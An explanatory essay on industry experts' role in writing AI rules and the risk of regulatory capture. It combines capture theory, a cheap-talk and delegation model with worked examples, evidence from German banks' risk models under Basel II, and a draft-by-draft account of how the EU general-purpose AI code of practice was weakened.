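# When technical experts from industry help write AI rules, and the risk of capture

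## What industry experts do for rule-makers, and what capture means

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) rely on technical advice, much of it from people who work for the companies being regulated. This is common in technical industries. Its best-known danger is capture, in which an industry gets the rules that should restrain it to serve its own interests instead.

A civil servant writing a rule on when a company must let an outside party test a new AI model needs to know what such tests can detect, how long they take, and whether a result for one version of a model still holds for the next. The people who know this best run the tests at the companies the rule will bind. Without their help, she may write a rule that is impossible to follow or too easy to satisfy. But if she asks them, she gets her facts from people whose employers will bear the cost of whatever she decides.

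Developer-affiliated experts are technical specialists who work for, are paid by, hold equity in or have recently left a company that builds AI models. Their affiliation doesn't make them wrong, but it means a civil servant has to judge what they tell her, often with no independent way to check it.

### Why companies hold the knowledge

*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, goes a little too far in placing the expertise needed to govern the most advanced AI almost entirely inside the regulated companies. Academics and independent testers publish a good deal about how to test models, and officials can read it. The knowledge outsiders lack is narrower and mostly concerns particular models.

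Companies use some models internally that they have not released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined the European Union's AI Act, two US state laws and a federal bill, and concluded that regulators cannot reliably find out which systems a company runs in-house, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Regulators can learn about a public product from users' complaints and researchers' tests, but they have no such signals for an internal model. An internal model may also behave differently from the public version, because companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. By contrast, nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the US regulator before they begin testing.

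Companies also keep most test results to themselves. The California and New York laws that Kwon and Casper studied require summaries of risk but let companies keep the underlying evaluation data, so regulators can read a company's conclusions but cannot redo the analysis.

Checking a company's work is also difficult for regulators. An official who wants to repeat a company's experiment on a large model needs a lot of computing power and colleagues who could run the experiment. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on how AI firms have concentrated control over data and computing power. Von Knebel reports that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more.

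*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) borrows a distinction from Collins and Evans between interactional expertise, which lets a regulator talk credibly with developers, and contributory expertise, which lets a person build the systems. AI governance relies on interactional expertise. A civil servant can follow an engineer's explanation and ask decent questions about it, yet fail to notice that a step is missing. Nolan McCarty's formal model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* describes an extreme case, in which the agency can learn about its field only by monitoring the firm's self-regulation.

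### From the statute to the test method

Legislators seldom write tests. A duty reaches a company through several layers of text, each more detailed than the one above, and different people decide each of them. For the civil servant's rule on testing, a full chain might look like this:

| Layer | Who decides the text | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Companies must test models that pose serious risks |
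| Regulator's guidance | The agency that enforces the statute | Which models count as posing serious risks |
| Code of practice | Drafters whom the regulator appoints, after rounds of comment | When a company brings in an outside tester, and what access the tester gets |
| Technical standard | A committee at a standards body, usually a private one | What makes a test valid and how to report the result |
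| Test method | Whoever builds the test: a company, a contractor or a government institute | The tasks, the number of attempts, the score that counts as dangerous |

The EU comes closest to having all five. A code of practice under the AI Act is voluntary. Providers (companies that put an AI model or system on the market) can sign and follow it to show that they meet their duties. A technical standard can carry more legal weight. When a private European body writes one at the European Commission's request and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it complies with the law the standard covers. In the United States, agencies more often turn a broad statute into binding rules themselves.

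Vague terms in higher-level rules leave decisions to people at lower levels. Kwon and Casper note that the California and New York laws use undefined terms such as "extensively" to mark which internal uses they cover. Under the EU rules, providers decide which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

The bottom layers can decide whether the duty has any effect, even though they look like administrative details. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A test that allows one attempt will miss the ability 95% of the time. A test that allows fifty independent attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of at least one success. The wording of the statute is the same in both cases. Few legislators would think to ask about the number of attempts, but any engineer who runs such tests would immediately.

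### Where the experts come in

Developer-affiliated experts can enter this chain at five points, which differ mainly in how much work they leave for the official.

Experts are least involved when they only give evidence, in a hearing or a private briefing. The official still writes every word of the rule but cannot see what the expert left out. Von Knebel warns that companies may share only a selected part of the evidence they hold.

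Experts also comment on drafts. US federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. Tran and colleagues gathered 2,664 substantive comments from 40 AI-related dockets (public files on proposed rules or requests for information) and extracted the sources each commenter cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture a regulator through information.

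That is useful evidence against the crudest version of the worry. But counting citations misses an engineer's unsourced remark that a certain test takes six weeks, which is the kind of knowledge outsiders lack. The study also measures only what commenters supply, not how it affects the rules. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on that effect, and the findings point both ways. Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time.

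On a committee, experts settle wording among themselves, and the official receives a text that already has agreement behind it. Von Knebel's example is the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines with only four ethicists among its 52 members. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight", and the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. (The other 48 did not all come from industry, so the ratio flatters the complaint somewhat.)

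Industry experts sometimes write the rules themselves. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, a study centred on US environmental rules, Wagner (2010) observes that agency staff who are short of time may feel relieved when industry writes the regulation, because the final rule arrives sooner. This may be true even of staff who began as true believers in the agency's mission. The official then has to find the faults in a finished text, and omissions are the hardest to find.

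Finally, experts join the government's staff, as permanent hires or on loan. Britain runs formal secondments into the civil service, and Canada's exchange programme aims to bring in 50 outside leaders from technology and other fields. This can give the government real expertise, but von Knebel argues that borrowed knowledge may deepen a regulator's dependence if the agency retains none of it once the loan ends.

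### What capture means

The suspicion that regulators come to favour the industries they regulate is much older than AI. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted it.

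George Stigler set out the economic theory of capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms want things only the state can give them, above all barriers against new competitors. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and its evidence was thin. One test found that states with longer railroad hauls allowed heavier trucks, which Stigler took as a sign that railroads blocked trucks where the two competed. But sparsely populated states would have long hauls anyway, and could allow heavier trucks because fewer people on the road would be at risk.

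In Stigler's account, firms obtain regulation in exchange for campaign contributions, jobs for party members and help at election time, and a politician who ignores a donor loses support. Technical experts have a different kind of influence, because an official who ignores the only people who understand a test may get the test wrong. Limits on donations don't reduce the official's dependence on these experts. One company may use both kinds of influence at once, and its lobbyists make technical claims too, but an expert's influence depends on being believed.

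Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly than Stigler did. In their definition, regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, by that industry's "intent and action". One lost argument over a clause would not meet this definition, and neither would a rule that benefits companies, since a rule that serves the public may also benefit them.

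They also treat capture as a matter of degree. A testing rule might be worth 100 to the public if its writers had full knowledge and no outside pressure. If company influence cuts its worth to 60, that is weak capture, and the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If influence turns the rule into paperwork whose burden outweighs its benefits, so that its worth falls to minus 10, that is strong capture, and the public would be better off with no rule. Influence can make a rule too burdensome or too lax. A test so expensive that only the largest companies can afford it would keep out rivals, as Stigler feared. A test so easy that it never delays a release would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, the weakening of rules that firms find costly.

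Neither Wagner nor the legal scholar James Kwak thinks that an industry has to buy anyone to get such results. Wagner's information capture happens because US agencies must consider everything that participants submit, and nothing requires participants to be brief. Groups with little money cannot keep up with the technical detail and drop out, leaving the agency with only the industry's material. This can happen even when officials are determined to resist it or the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. In AI, the term also covers cases where a company gains influence because it supplies most of the information the regulator has.

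Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes influence through shared outlook. Regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. Some of the support comes from laboratory experiments. In one, players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were in effect random. Kwak also tells of a bank executive in 2010 who introduced himself to someone he took for a visitor from the new US consumer finance bureau. The person, who worked for the bank's own regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." The story is weak evidence, and Kwak admits that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture was the deciding cause. In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, he wrote that the hard part was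 telling it apart from plain ideology.

These accounts disagree about intent. Carpenter and Moss would not count Wagner's unplanned version as capture, because nobody set out to bend the rule. The rule is just as bad for the public either way, but intent matters a great deal to a company accused of capture, as does the separate problem of proving it. Under a broader working definition, an industry captures regulation when its own action bends the rules away from the public interest and towards itself, even if the engineers and officials all act in good faith.

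When industry experts help write rules, it is not necessarily capture. An engineer who tells a civil servant that her draft requires a test nobody can run helps both his employer and the public.

Whether one wants AI rules at all depends partly on how much capture one expects. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a specific technology tend to end up controlled by the dominant firms, and he would rather leave AI to general law such as tort and contract. He has other reasons too, including legislators' poor record of forecasting technology. But his argument from capture works only if strong capture is common, because a weakly captured rule is still better than none. Moss and Carpenter, in the closing chapter of their book, suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak. That is an informed guess, drawn mostly from older American regulation in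 areas such as drugs and transport.

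## What their information is worth, and when to let them decide

An expert who leans towards his employer can still tell a regulator something she needs to know. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the model economists usually start from to work out how much his information is worth to her. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it leads to the result that if the expert's interests are close to the regulator's, she does better by letting him choose the rule than by asking his advice and choosing it herself.

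### Why a biased expert can only speak roughly

In a simple version of the civil servant's rule on outside testing, she sets one number, the days that testers get with a new model before its release. The right number is between 0 and 100, and as far as she knows every value is equally likely. The company's engineer knows the right number exactly, but he wants 10 days fewer because delay costs his employer money. Both of them know about this 10-day difference. He advises her before she sets the number, and she has no way to check what he tells her.

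If the regulator took the expert at his word, he would report a figure 10 below the truth. Knowing this, she would add 10 back. He would expect that and subtract 20, and so on, so she can't rely on any exact figure he gives.

A rough statement does survive. Suppose he tells her only "70 or more" or "under 70", and she responds with the middle of the range, 85 days or 35. If the truth is 80, he wants 70, which is closer to 85, so he honestly reports the higher range. If the truth is 60, he wants 50, which is closer to 35, and again he is honest. At exactly 70 he wants 60, which is 25 days from either answer, so he doesn't care which she hears. Crawford and Sobel proved that advice in such a model always takes this form: the expert in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied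 a correct one. The theorem stands.)

"Under 70" covers more than twice as many days as "70 or more" because she learns little when he asks for a short test, which he wants anyway, and much more when he admits that a long test is necessary.

The best strictness of the rule is θ, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The regulator sets a strictness y, and her loss is (y − θ)², so a miss of 20 days is four times as bad as a miss of 10. The expert's loss is (y − (θ − b))². The number b is the expert bias, the gap between the rules he and the regulator would choose if both knew the same facts. In the testing example, b is 0.1. A positive b doesn't make him dishonest, since he might sincerely think she overrates the danger.

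### Four arrangements

If she decides without advice, her best guess is 0.5. Her average squared miss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, which corresponds to a typical miss of 29 days. Advice helps her only if it makes the average squared miss smaller.

If she listens and then decides, her loss depends on N, the number of intervals the conversation can support. At each boundary between two intervals, the expert must be indifferent between the two rules she would set, which makes each interval 4b longer than the next stricter one. The shortest interval then has length 1/N − 2(N−1)b, which must be positive, so N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. Adding up her losses across the intervals gives 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. The first term is the loss from hearing only an interval, even if all the intervals were equal in length. The second is the extra loss from their being unequal.

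With b = 0.1, the condition for three intervals fails because 1.2 is not below 1, so N is 2 and the loss is 0.031. Once b reaches 0.25, even two intervals are too many, so at b = 0.3 the expert's advice is worth nothing to the regulator. These are optimistic results, because there is always another equilibrium in which she ignores him and he has no reason to say anything useful.

She could instead let the expert decide. He picks θ − b, so the rule is always off by b and the loss is b². *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a decision-maker prefers this to asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her own uncertainty. When N is 2 or more, the second term of the advice formula alone is at least b², so whenever advice is worth anything in this model, handing over the decision is worth more. She accepts a small, known error, and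 in return the rule uses everything he knows.

Limited delegation lies between these. The regulator sets bounds in advance, and the expert chooses freely within them. The idea goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström, and Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out in general which set of choices to leave open. They found that a single unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Here the range needs only a floor, because the expert never wants a rule that is too strict.

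The best floor is at b. It matters only when the expert would like to go below it, which happens when the truth is under 2b. The average truth in those cases is b, so the floor is right on average where it applies. Everywhere else the rule is still off by b. The total loss is b² − 4b³/3.

| Arrangement | Regulator's loss | Bias b = 0.1 | Bias b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide without advice | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
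| Listen, then decide | 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Let the expert decide | b² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Let him decide above a floor of b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With the small bias, the engineer's advice removes about 63% of the loss she would suffer deciding alone, and letting him decide removes 88%. The 10-day minimum hardly matters, because he would seldom choose fewer days.

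With the large bias, the ranking changes, because his advice is worthless and letting him choose freely is worse than her guessing blind. But his knowledge still has value, and a 30-day minimum recovers some of it, cutting the loss by about a third. Under that minimum, he gets to choose only when the right answer is above 60 days, and then he chooses 30 days too few.

The 0.090 loss in the table assumes, as the textbook model does, that the expert can choose a strictness below zero, but a testing period can't be negative. If strictness can't go below zero, that limit acts as a floor, though a poorly placed one. The loss is then 0.072, and even delegation with no added restrictions beats guessing.

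### Keeping the promise

Limited delegation works only if the regulator leaves the engineer's decision alone. Suppose he sets 50 days under a bias of 10. She now knows the right answer is 60 and will be tempted to correct him. If he expects the correction, he will set 40, and they are back to a conversation in which she can't rely on any exact number he gives. So she has to publish a rule she knows is slightly too lax, which is uncomfortable to explain to a parliamentary committee.

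Dessein found that keeping a right of veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because an expert who fears rejection proposes whatever will pass, so she learns less from the proposal about what he knows. Bounds on his choice work better because she sets them before he chooses.

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, considered every binding procedure that turns the expert's report into a decision, including procedures with a random element but excluding payments between the parties. None did better than the simple bound. (They give the expert the opposite bias, so their bound is a cap at 1 − b, the mirror image of the floor.) They also found that once b exceeds 1/2, the expert's information is useless under all of these procedures, and the regulator may as well fix the rule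 at 0.5.

They also looked at neutral mediators. A mediator hears the expert in private and makes a recommendation that the regulator is free to reject. The best possible mediator sometimes recommends a number unrelated to what he heard, so the expert's words have less effect on the outcome and he has less reason to shade them. The regulator still loses b(1−b)/3, which is 0.030 for the small bias and 0.070 for the large one, compared with 0.009 and 0.054 under the floor. A ministry also seems unlikely to hire someone to add noise to its briefings.

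Talking for longer helps a little. For biases up to 1/8, two rounds of conversation do as well as the best mediator. For biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) showed that the gains grow with the length of the conversation. The table's result that advice is worthless at b = 0.3 therefore holds only for a single statement, such as a written comment on a draft. A series of meetings could yield some useful information, though no finite number of rounds matches the mediator's 0.070.

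### A second expert, and claims the regulator can check

Officials who distrust an adviser often consult a second one. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. In their model, consulting both always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions, and never helps if they are biased in the same direction.

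A regulator who hears from two companies that both want shorter testing periods learns nothing more from the second, at least if both know the same things. An engineer from a company and a researcher from a group that campaigns for longer tests are a better pair, even though the researcher is biased too. If the engineer wrongly claims that 30 days is enough, the researcher has a reason to contradict him. Consulting each of them once still doesn't bring out the whole truth, but Krishna and Morgan showed that a longer debate with a right of rebuttal can.

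But real companies know different things, and sometimes want different things, so a second engineer may be worth hearing after all. And an opposing expert without access to the company's models can't play the role described in the theory, because he doesn't know when the engineer is wrong.

All of this concerns claims that the regulator cannot verify. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with a theory, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which experts can withhold evidence but cannot lie. That theory predicts that the regulator can learn almost everything without forcing anyone to disclose. Suppose that a company can hand over test records that prove how many days are necessary. A company that needs only 20 days will show its records. The regulator then infers that a silent company probably needs more days than average, and she sets a longer period for it.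 That gives companies in the middle a reason to show their records too, so she infers that those still silent need even more. The process continues until a company that shows nothing gets the strictest rule.

This reasoning fails if the regulator can't tell whether the records exist, because silence might mean that the company ran the test and disliked the result, or that it never ran the test. Kwon and Casper found that regulators are often in this position with models that companies use only internally. The reasoning also depends on the regulator being prepared to treat silence as bad news and impose the strict rule. Legal floors and public testing, discussed later, are practical ways to set the bounds and turn companies' claims into something she can check.

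### What banks did with their own risk models

Some of the strongest evidence on what happens when firms supply the technical inputs for rules that bind them comes from banking. Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own statistical models to estimate each loan's risk. The main input was the probability that the borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and a bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

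*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines the results of this change using the German central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach, and they held about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the old fixed charges. The banks reported default estimates for both kinds, but a low estimate reduced their required capital only for the first. Many firms borrowed from two of these banks at once. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default in the coming year, in cases where only one estimate affected a capital requirement.

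Where the estimate counted, it was 22 to 29% lower. For a typical loan that cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%.

Loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often than the same banks' other loans, although the banks had predicted the reverse. On average, they predicted that 1.8% of the model-based loans would default, and 2.6% did. For the other loans they predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The gap was proportionally widest where a low estimate saved the most capital. Among the quarter of model-based loans that the banks rated safest, they predicted that about 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. For the same borrower in the same year, banks with thinner capital reported lower risks than better-capitalised banks. Behn and colleagues estimate that if the requirement had followed actual defaults, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital against the uncollateralised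 part of the model-based loans, 76% more than they had to hold.

The banks seem to have had a fair idea of the risk, because they charged higher interest on the model-based loans, 8.8% on average against 7.9% on the others. Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud, and they consider more innocent explanations. One is that when several banks assess a borrower, the most optimistic one tends to win the loan, so a bank's new loans will be riskier than its model predicts even if nobody cheats. But that doesn't easily explain the higher interest rates. They also don't claim that the banks had captured the supervisors, and the evidence fits naive supervisors as well as captured ones.

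Supervisors would have had difficulty noticing the problem. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and the problem was concentrated in loans they made after the reform. Supervisors also checked models one at a time, with less data on each, and did not see the interest rates.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the regulator discounts what she hears. The Basel formula instead used the banks' reported numbers without adjustment, on the assumption that estimates would match defaults on average. This gave the banks something close to delegated authority over their own requirements, subject to approval of the method. Unlike the constant bias in the model, the banks' bias grew with what they stood to gain. The more inputs the rules let a bank estimate for itself, the further its requirements diverged from its actual losses.

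Regulators responded with a form of limited delegation. The later Basel III package raises the minimum default probability that a bank may use and adds an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement below the standard one. Behn and colleagues support such limits. They doubt that models built by supervisors would have fixed the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. They leave open whether the earlier reform, which let banks use their own models, was bad overall, as it may have directed credit better.

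The comparison with bank lending is a warning for AI rules that rely on a company's own risk estimates, and if anything it understates the problem. Loan defaults are frequent and recorded. Behn and colleagues had nearly 300,000 observations of loans and could see within a year whether the borrower had defaulted. AI regulators have no comparable record of the harms that companies estimate, and some of those harms have never happened, so a bias of the same size could last much longer before anyone measured it.

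### Where the model misleads

The regulator in the model knows the engineer's bias, b, but a real one doesn't, and the engineer may not know it himself. A bad guess adds little to her loss if she uses a floor. Suppose she can't tell whether the bias is 0.1 or 0.3 and sets the floor at 0.2. Her loss is 0.010 if the bias is 0.1 and 0.057 if it is 0.3, compared with 0.009 and 0.054 under the ideal floor for each. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, reached a similar conclusion more generally. A regulator could try to sort experts by offering them different terms, but when large errors hurt her enough, the best policy is to set the same bound for everyone.

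A more serious difficulty is that she may not know which way the expert leans. A company that can easily afford long tests might want the period to be too long, to shut out smaller rivals, which was Stigler's worry. A floor doesn't protect against that. Laussel and Long (2019) studied a related problem, in which voters write a constitution to bind a politician whose preferences they don't know. They found that the best constitution has both a floor and a cap, and that the two should be further apart when voters are less sure what the right policy will be. A legislature writing a statute for a new technology knows little about the people who will choose the rule, which is a reason to set both a floor and a cap, and little about what the rule should be, which is a reason to set them far apart.

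The model also assumes that the expert already knows the answer, but in practice the company decides which tests to run. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, let the expert choose what to find out. An expert who will make the decision himself learns only what serves him, while one who has to persuade a decision-maker has a reason to learn things useful to both, since otherwise she will discount his advice. Taking advice can then work better than delegating, which reverses Dessein's ranking. This may be the most relevant amendment for AI, because much of what regulators want to know about a new AI model is unknown until a company chooses to investigate.

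Finally, the table measures every loss against the rule the regulator would choose, and her aims may be wrong. Suppose that, compared with what would serve the public best, she wants 20 more days of testing, because nobody blames an official for too much testing, and the engineer wants 10 fewer. Measured against her aims, his bias is 0.3, and letting him decide looks worse than ignoring him. Yet the public's loss would be 0.010 under his rule and 0.040 under the rule she would write with perfect information.

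The error can also run the other way, and then it is harder to notice. Suppose a regulator has absorbed the industry's outlook, in the way Kwak describes, and wants 20 days fewer than the public needs. An engineer who wants 30 fewer than the public needs seems to her to have a bias of only 0.1. She lets him decide, which is the right choice given her own preferences, and calculates a loss of 0.010. The public's loss is 0.090, which is more than if she had never asked him and had picked 50 days, the middle of the range.

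## The EU codes of practice for AI

In 2024 the European Union delegated the details of its AI rules to independent experts. The AI Act sets the duties, and the AI Office, a new unit of the European Commission, appointed the experts to turn those duties into a code of practice that engineers could follow. The Commission and the member states kept the right to reject the code. AI companies did not write it, but they commented on every draft and had their own workshops with the experts.

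### What the Act asks and what a signature brings

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks. Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of such a model to document it for the authorities, give information about it to companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Some exceptions apply to open-source models.

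Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that are specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.

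Unlike the requirements above, the code specifies which risks a company has to test for and whether an outsider has to run the tests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code describes the benefits of signing. The Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and in the early months it would presume good faith if they had not yet put everything in place. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

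The code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it, though following it does not conclusively prove compliance, even for signatories.

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024 to lead four working groups. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance. The vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel of Stanford University and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Most of the thirteen worked at universities or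 research institutes.

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that the Office had selected them partly for their independence, "including absence of financial interests", and did not explain how the Office had checked this. The criterion should rule out a company's employees and shareholders, but a declaration of interests would not reveal the influence through shared outlook and social networks that Kwak describes.

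Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the date set in the AI Act. They received 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the November draft and 336 on the December draft. Participants could comment on the December draft from 19 December to 15 January, and on the March draft for 19 days.

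Providers also got their own workshops with the chairs, and a fourth round was planned for late March. The Commission justified these workshops by saying that providers were the code's "main addressees". That is a fair reason to hear them, since they know best whether a measure is workable, but it doesn't explain why other participants couldn't listen.

To support the work, the Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Sources told the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the three managed participants, prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The summaries are the main concern because, with more than 300 submissions on a draft and a few weeks to revise it, whoever condenses the comments has some control over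 which ones the chairs notice.

### Three provisions, draft by draft

The December draft is unusually informative because the chairs attached notes explaining many of their changes. The chairs described commenters by group without naming companies, but leaked lobbying papers reveal some of the names.

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
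| Outside evaluation of models | Providers submit risk assessments to independent experts | A duty in defined cases, with a fallback to the provider's own tests | A duty before release unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | A duty unless the model is as safe as a proven reference model, or a search finds no qualified evaluator |
| Large-scale discrimination | A systemic risk | One of five systemic risks that every provider must assess | On the list of risks for "potential consideration" | Not among the four named risks |
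| Copyright in data from third parties | "Due diligence" on datasets | "Due diligence" on datasets | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No specific duty |

The November draft had providers submit their risk assessments to independent experts, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft general-purpose AI code of practice*. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024), the chairs reported that providers objected that there were too few qualified outside testers, that the rule might turn into a licensing regime in which no model could go on sale without approval, and that the assessments might be needless and onerous. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release.

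The chairs kept the requirement for independent assessment but added exceptions. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests and explain why. Providers could reject an assessor's recommendations as long as they recorded the disagreement, and they had to give the AI Office the results only when the model went on sale. The final text also requires providers to appoint independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as a reference model already shown to be safe, or an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable.

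The objection about scarce testers was a factual claim, plausible in 2024, but the scarcity depends partly on the companies, because outsiders can't gain experience testing models that companies won't let them see. The objection about licensing expressed a preference about the law, but the chairs had a good reason to accept it because the Act requires no approval before release. The compromise seems reasonable to that extent. Its weakness is that the provider first judges whether an exception applies, and the AI Office can only check afterwards.

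According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, the November list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control and automated AI research. In December the chairs kept discrimination among five mandatory risks and created a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", which covered privacy, surveillance and other threats to fundamental rights.

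In confidential papers to member states, Google and Microsoft then used identical words to ask for discrimination to move to the optional category, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). In March the chairs moved it, so that providers would have to assess it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Eight current and former MEPs expressed "great concern" to the Commission. The final text requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, and must consider risks to fundamental rights when they do.

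The companies had a legal argument, since the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and a crude model that sorts job applications can discriminate just as an advanced one can. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and the chairs had worked from it in December when they kept discrimination on the list. The law did not change between December and March. In that time the chairs received 336 sets of comments and took part in a round of workshops, and the two companies' papers were only part of that input.

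AI companies train models partly on datasets that other organisations have collected. Early drafts of the code would have required providers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on such datasets. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would force them to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and reverse the burden of proof. Authors thought the burden already fell wrongly on them. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council said that companies had taken their work without asking "and now we have to prove they used it".

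In March the duty shrank to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the data, and the final text drops it. The remaining measures cover a company's copyright policy, its own web crawling, authors' opt-outs, infringing outputs and complaints. The Act's general copyright duty still applies, but the companies got everything they wanted on this provision. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

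Some other changes came closer to reflecting useful advice. For example, the November draft required the safety report sent to the AI Office to match the one the company used for its release decision. The chairs dropped this requirement after some commenters warned that company lawyers might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. An outsider might never have thought of this effect and can't easily check how large it is. The drawback is that the Office now reads a report written for it, which may differ from the one the company relied on.

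The chairs rejected some comments. Commenters complained that a duty to report large training runs would force them to estimate computing power in advance. The chairs needed no inside knowledge to reply that such runs cost so much that a company was unlikely to start one without an estimate.

The March draft removed the performance indicators from every part of the code. One indicator in the December draft was that independent assessors should get access to a released model within 30 days of asking. The chairs told participants not to expect any indicators in the final version, and said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. Without a deadline like the 30-day one, a phrase such as "sufficient access" leaves the company to decide, at least at first, how long an assessor waits.

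### The campaigners' investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access* on 30 April 2025. They interviewed insiders, several of them anonymous, and analysed lobbying papers. They concluded that the largest technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the code.

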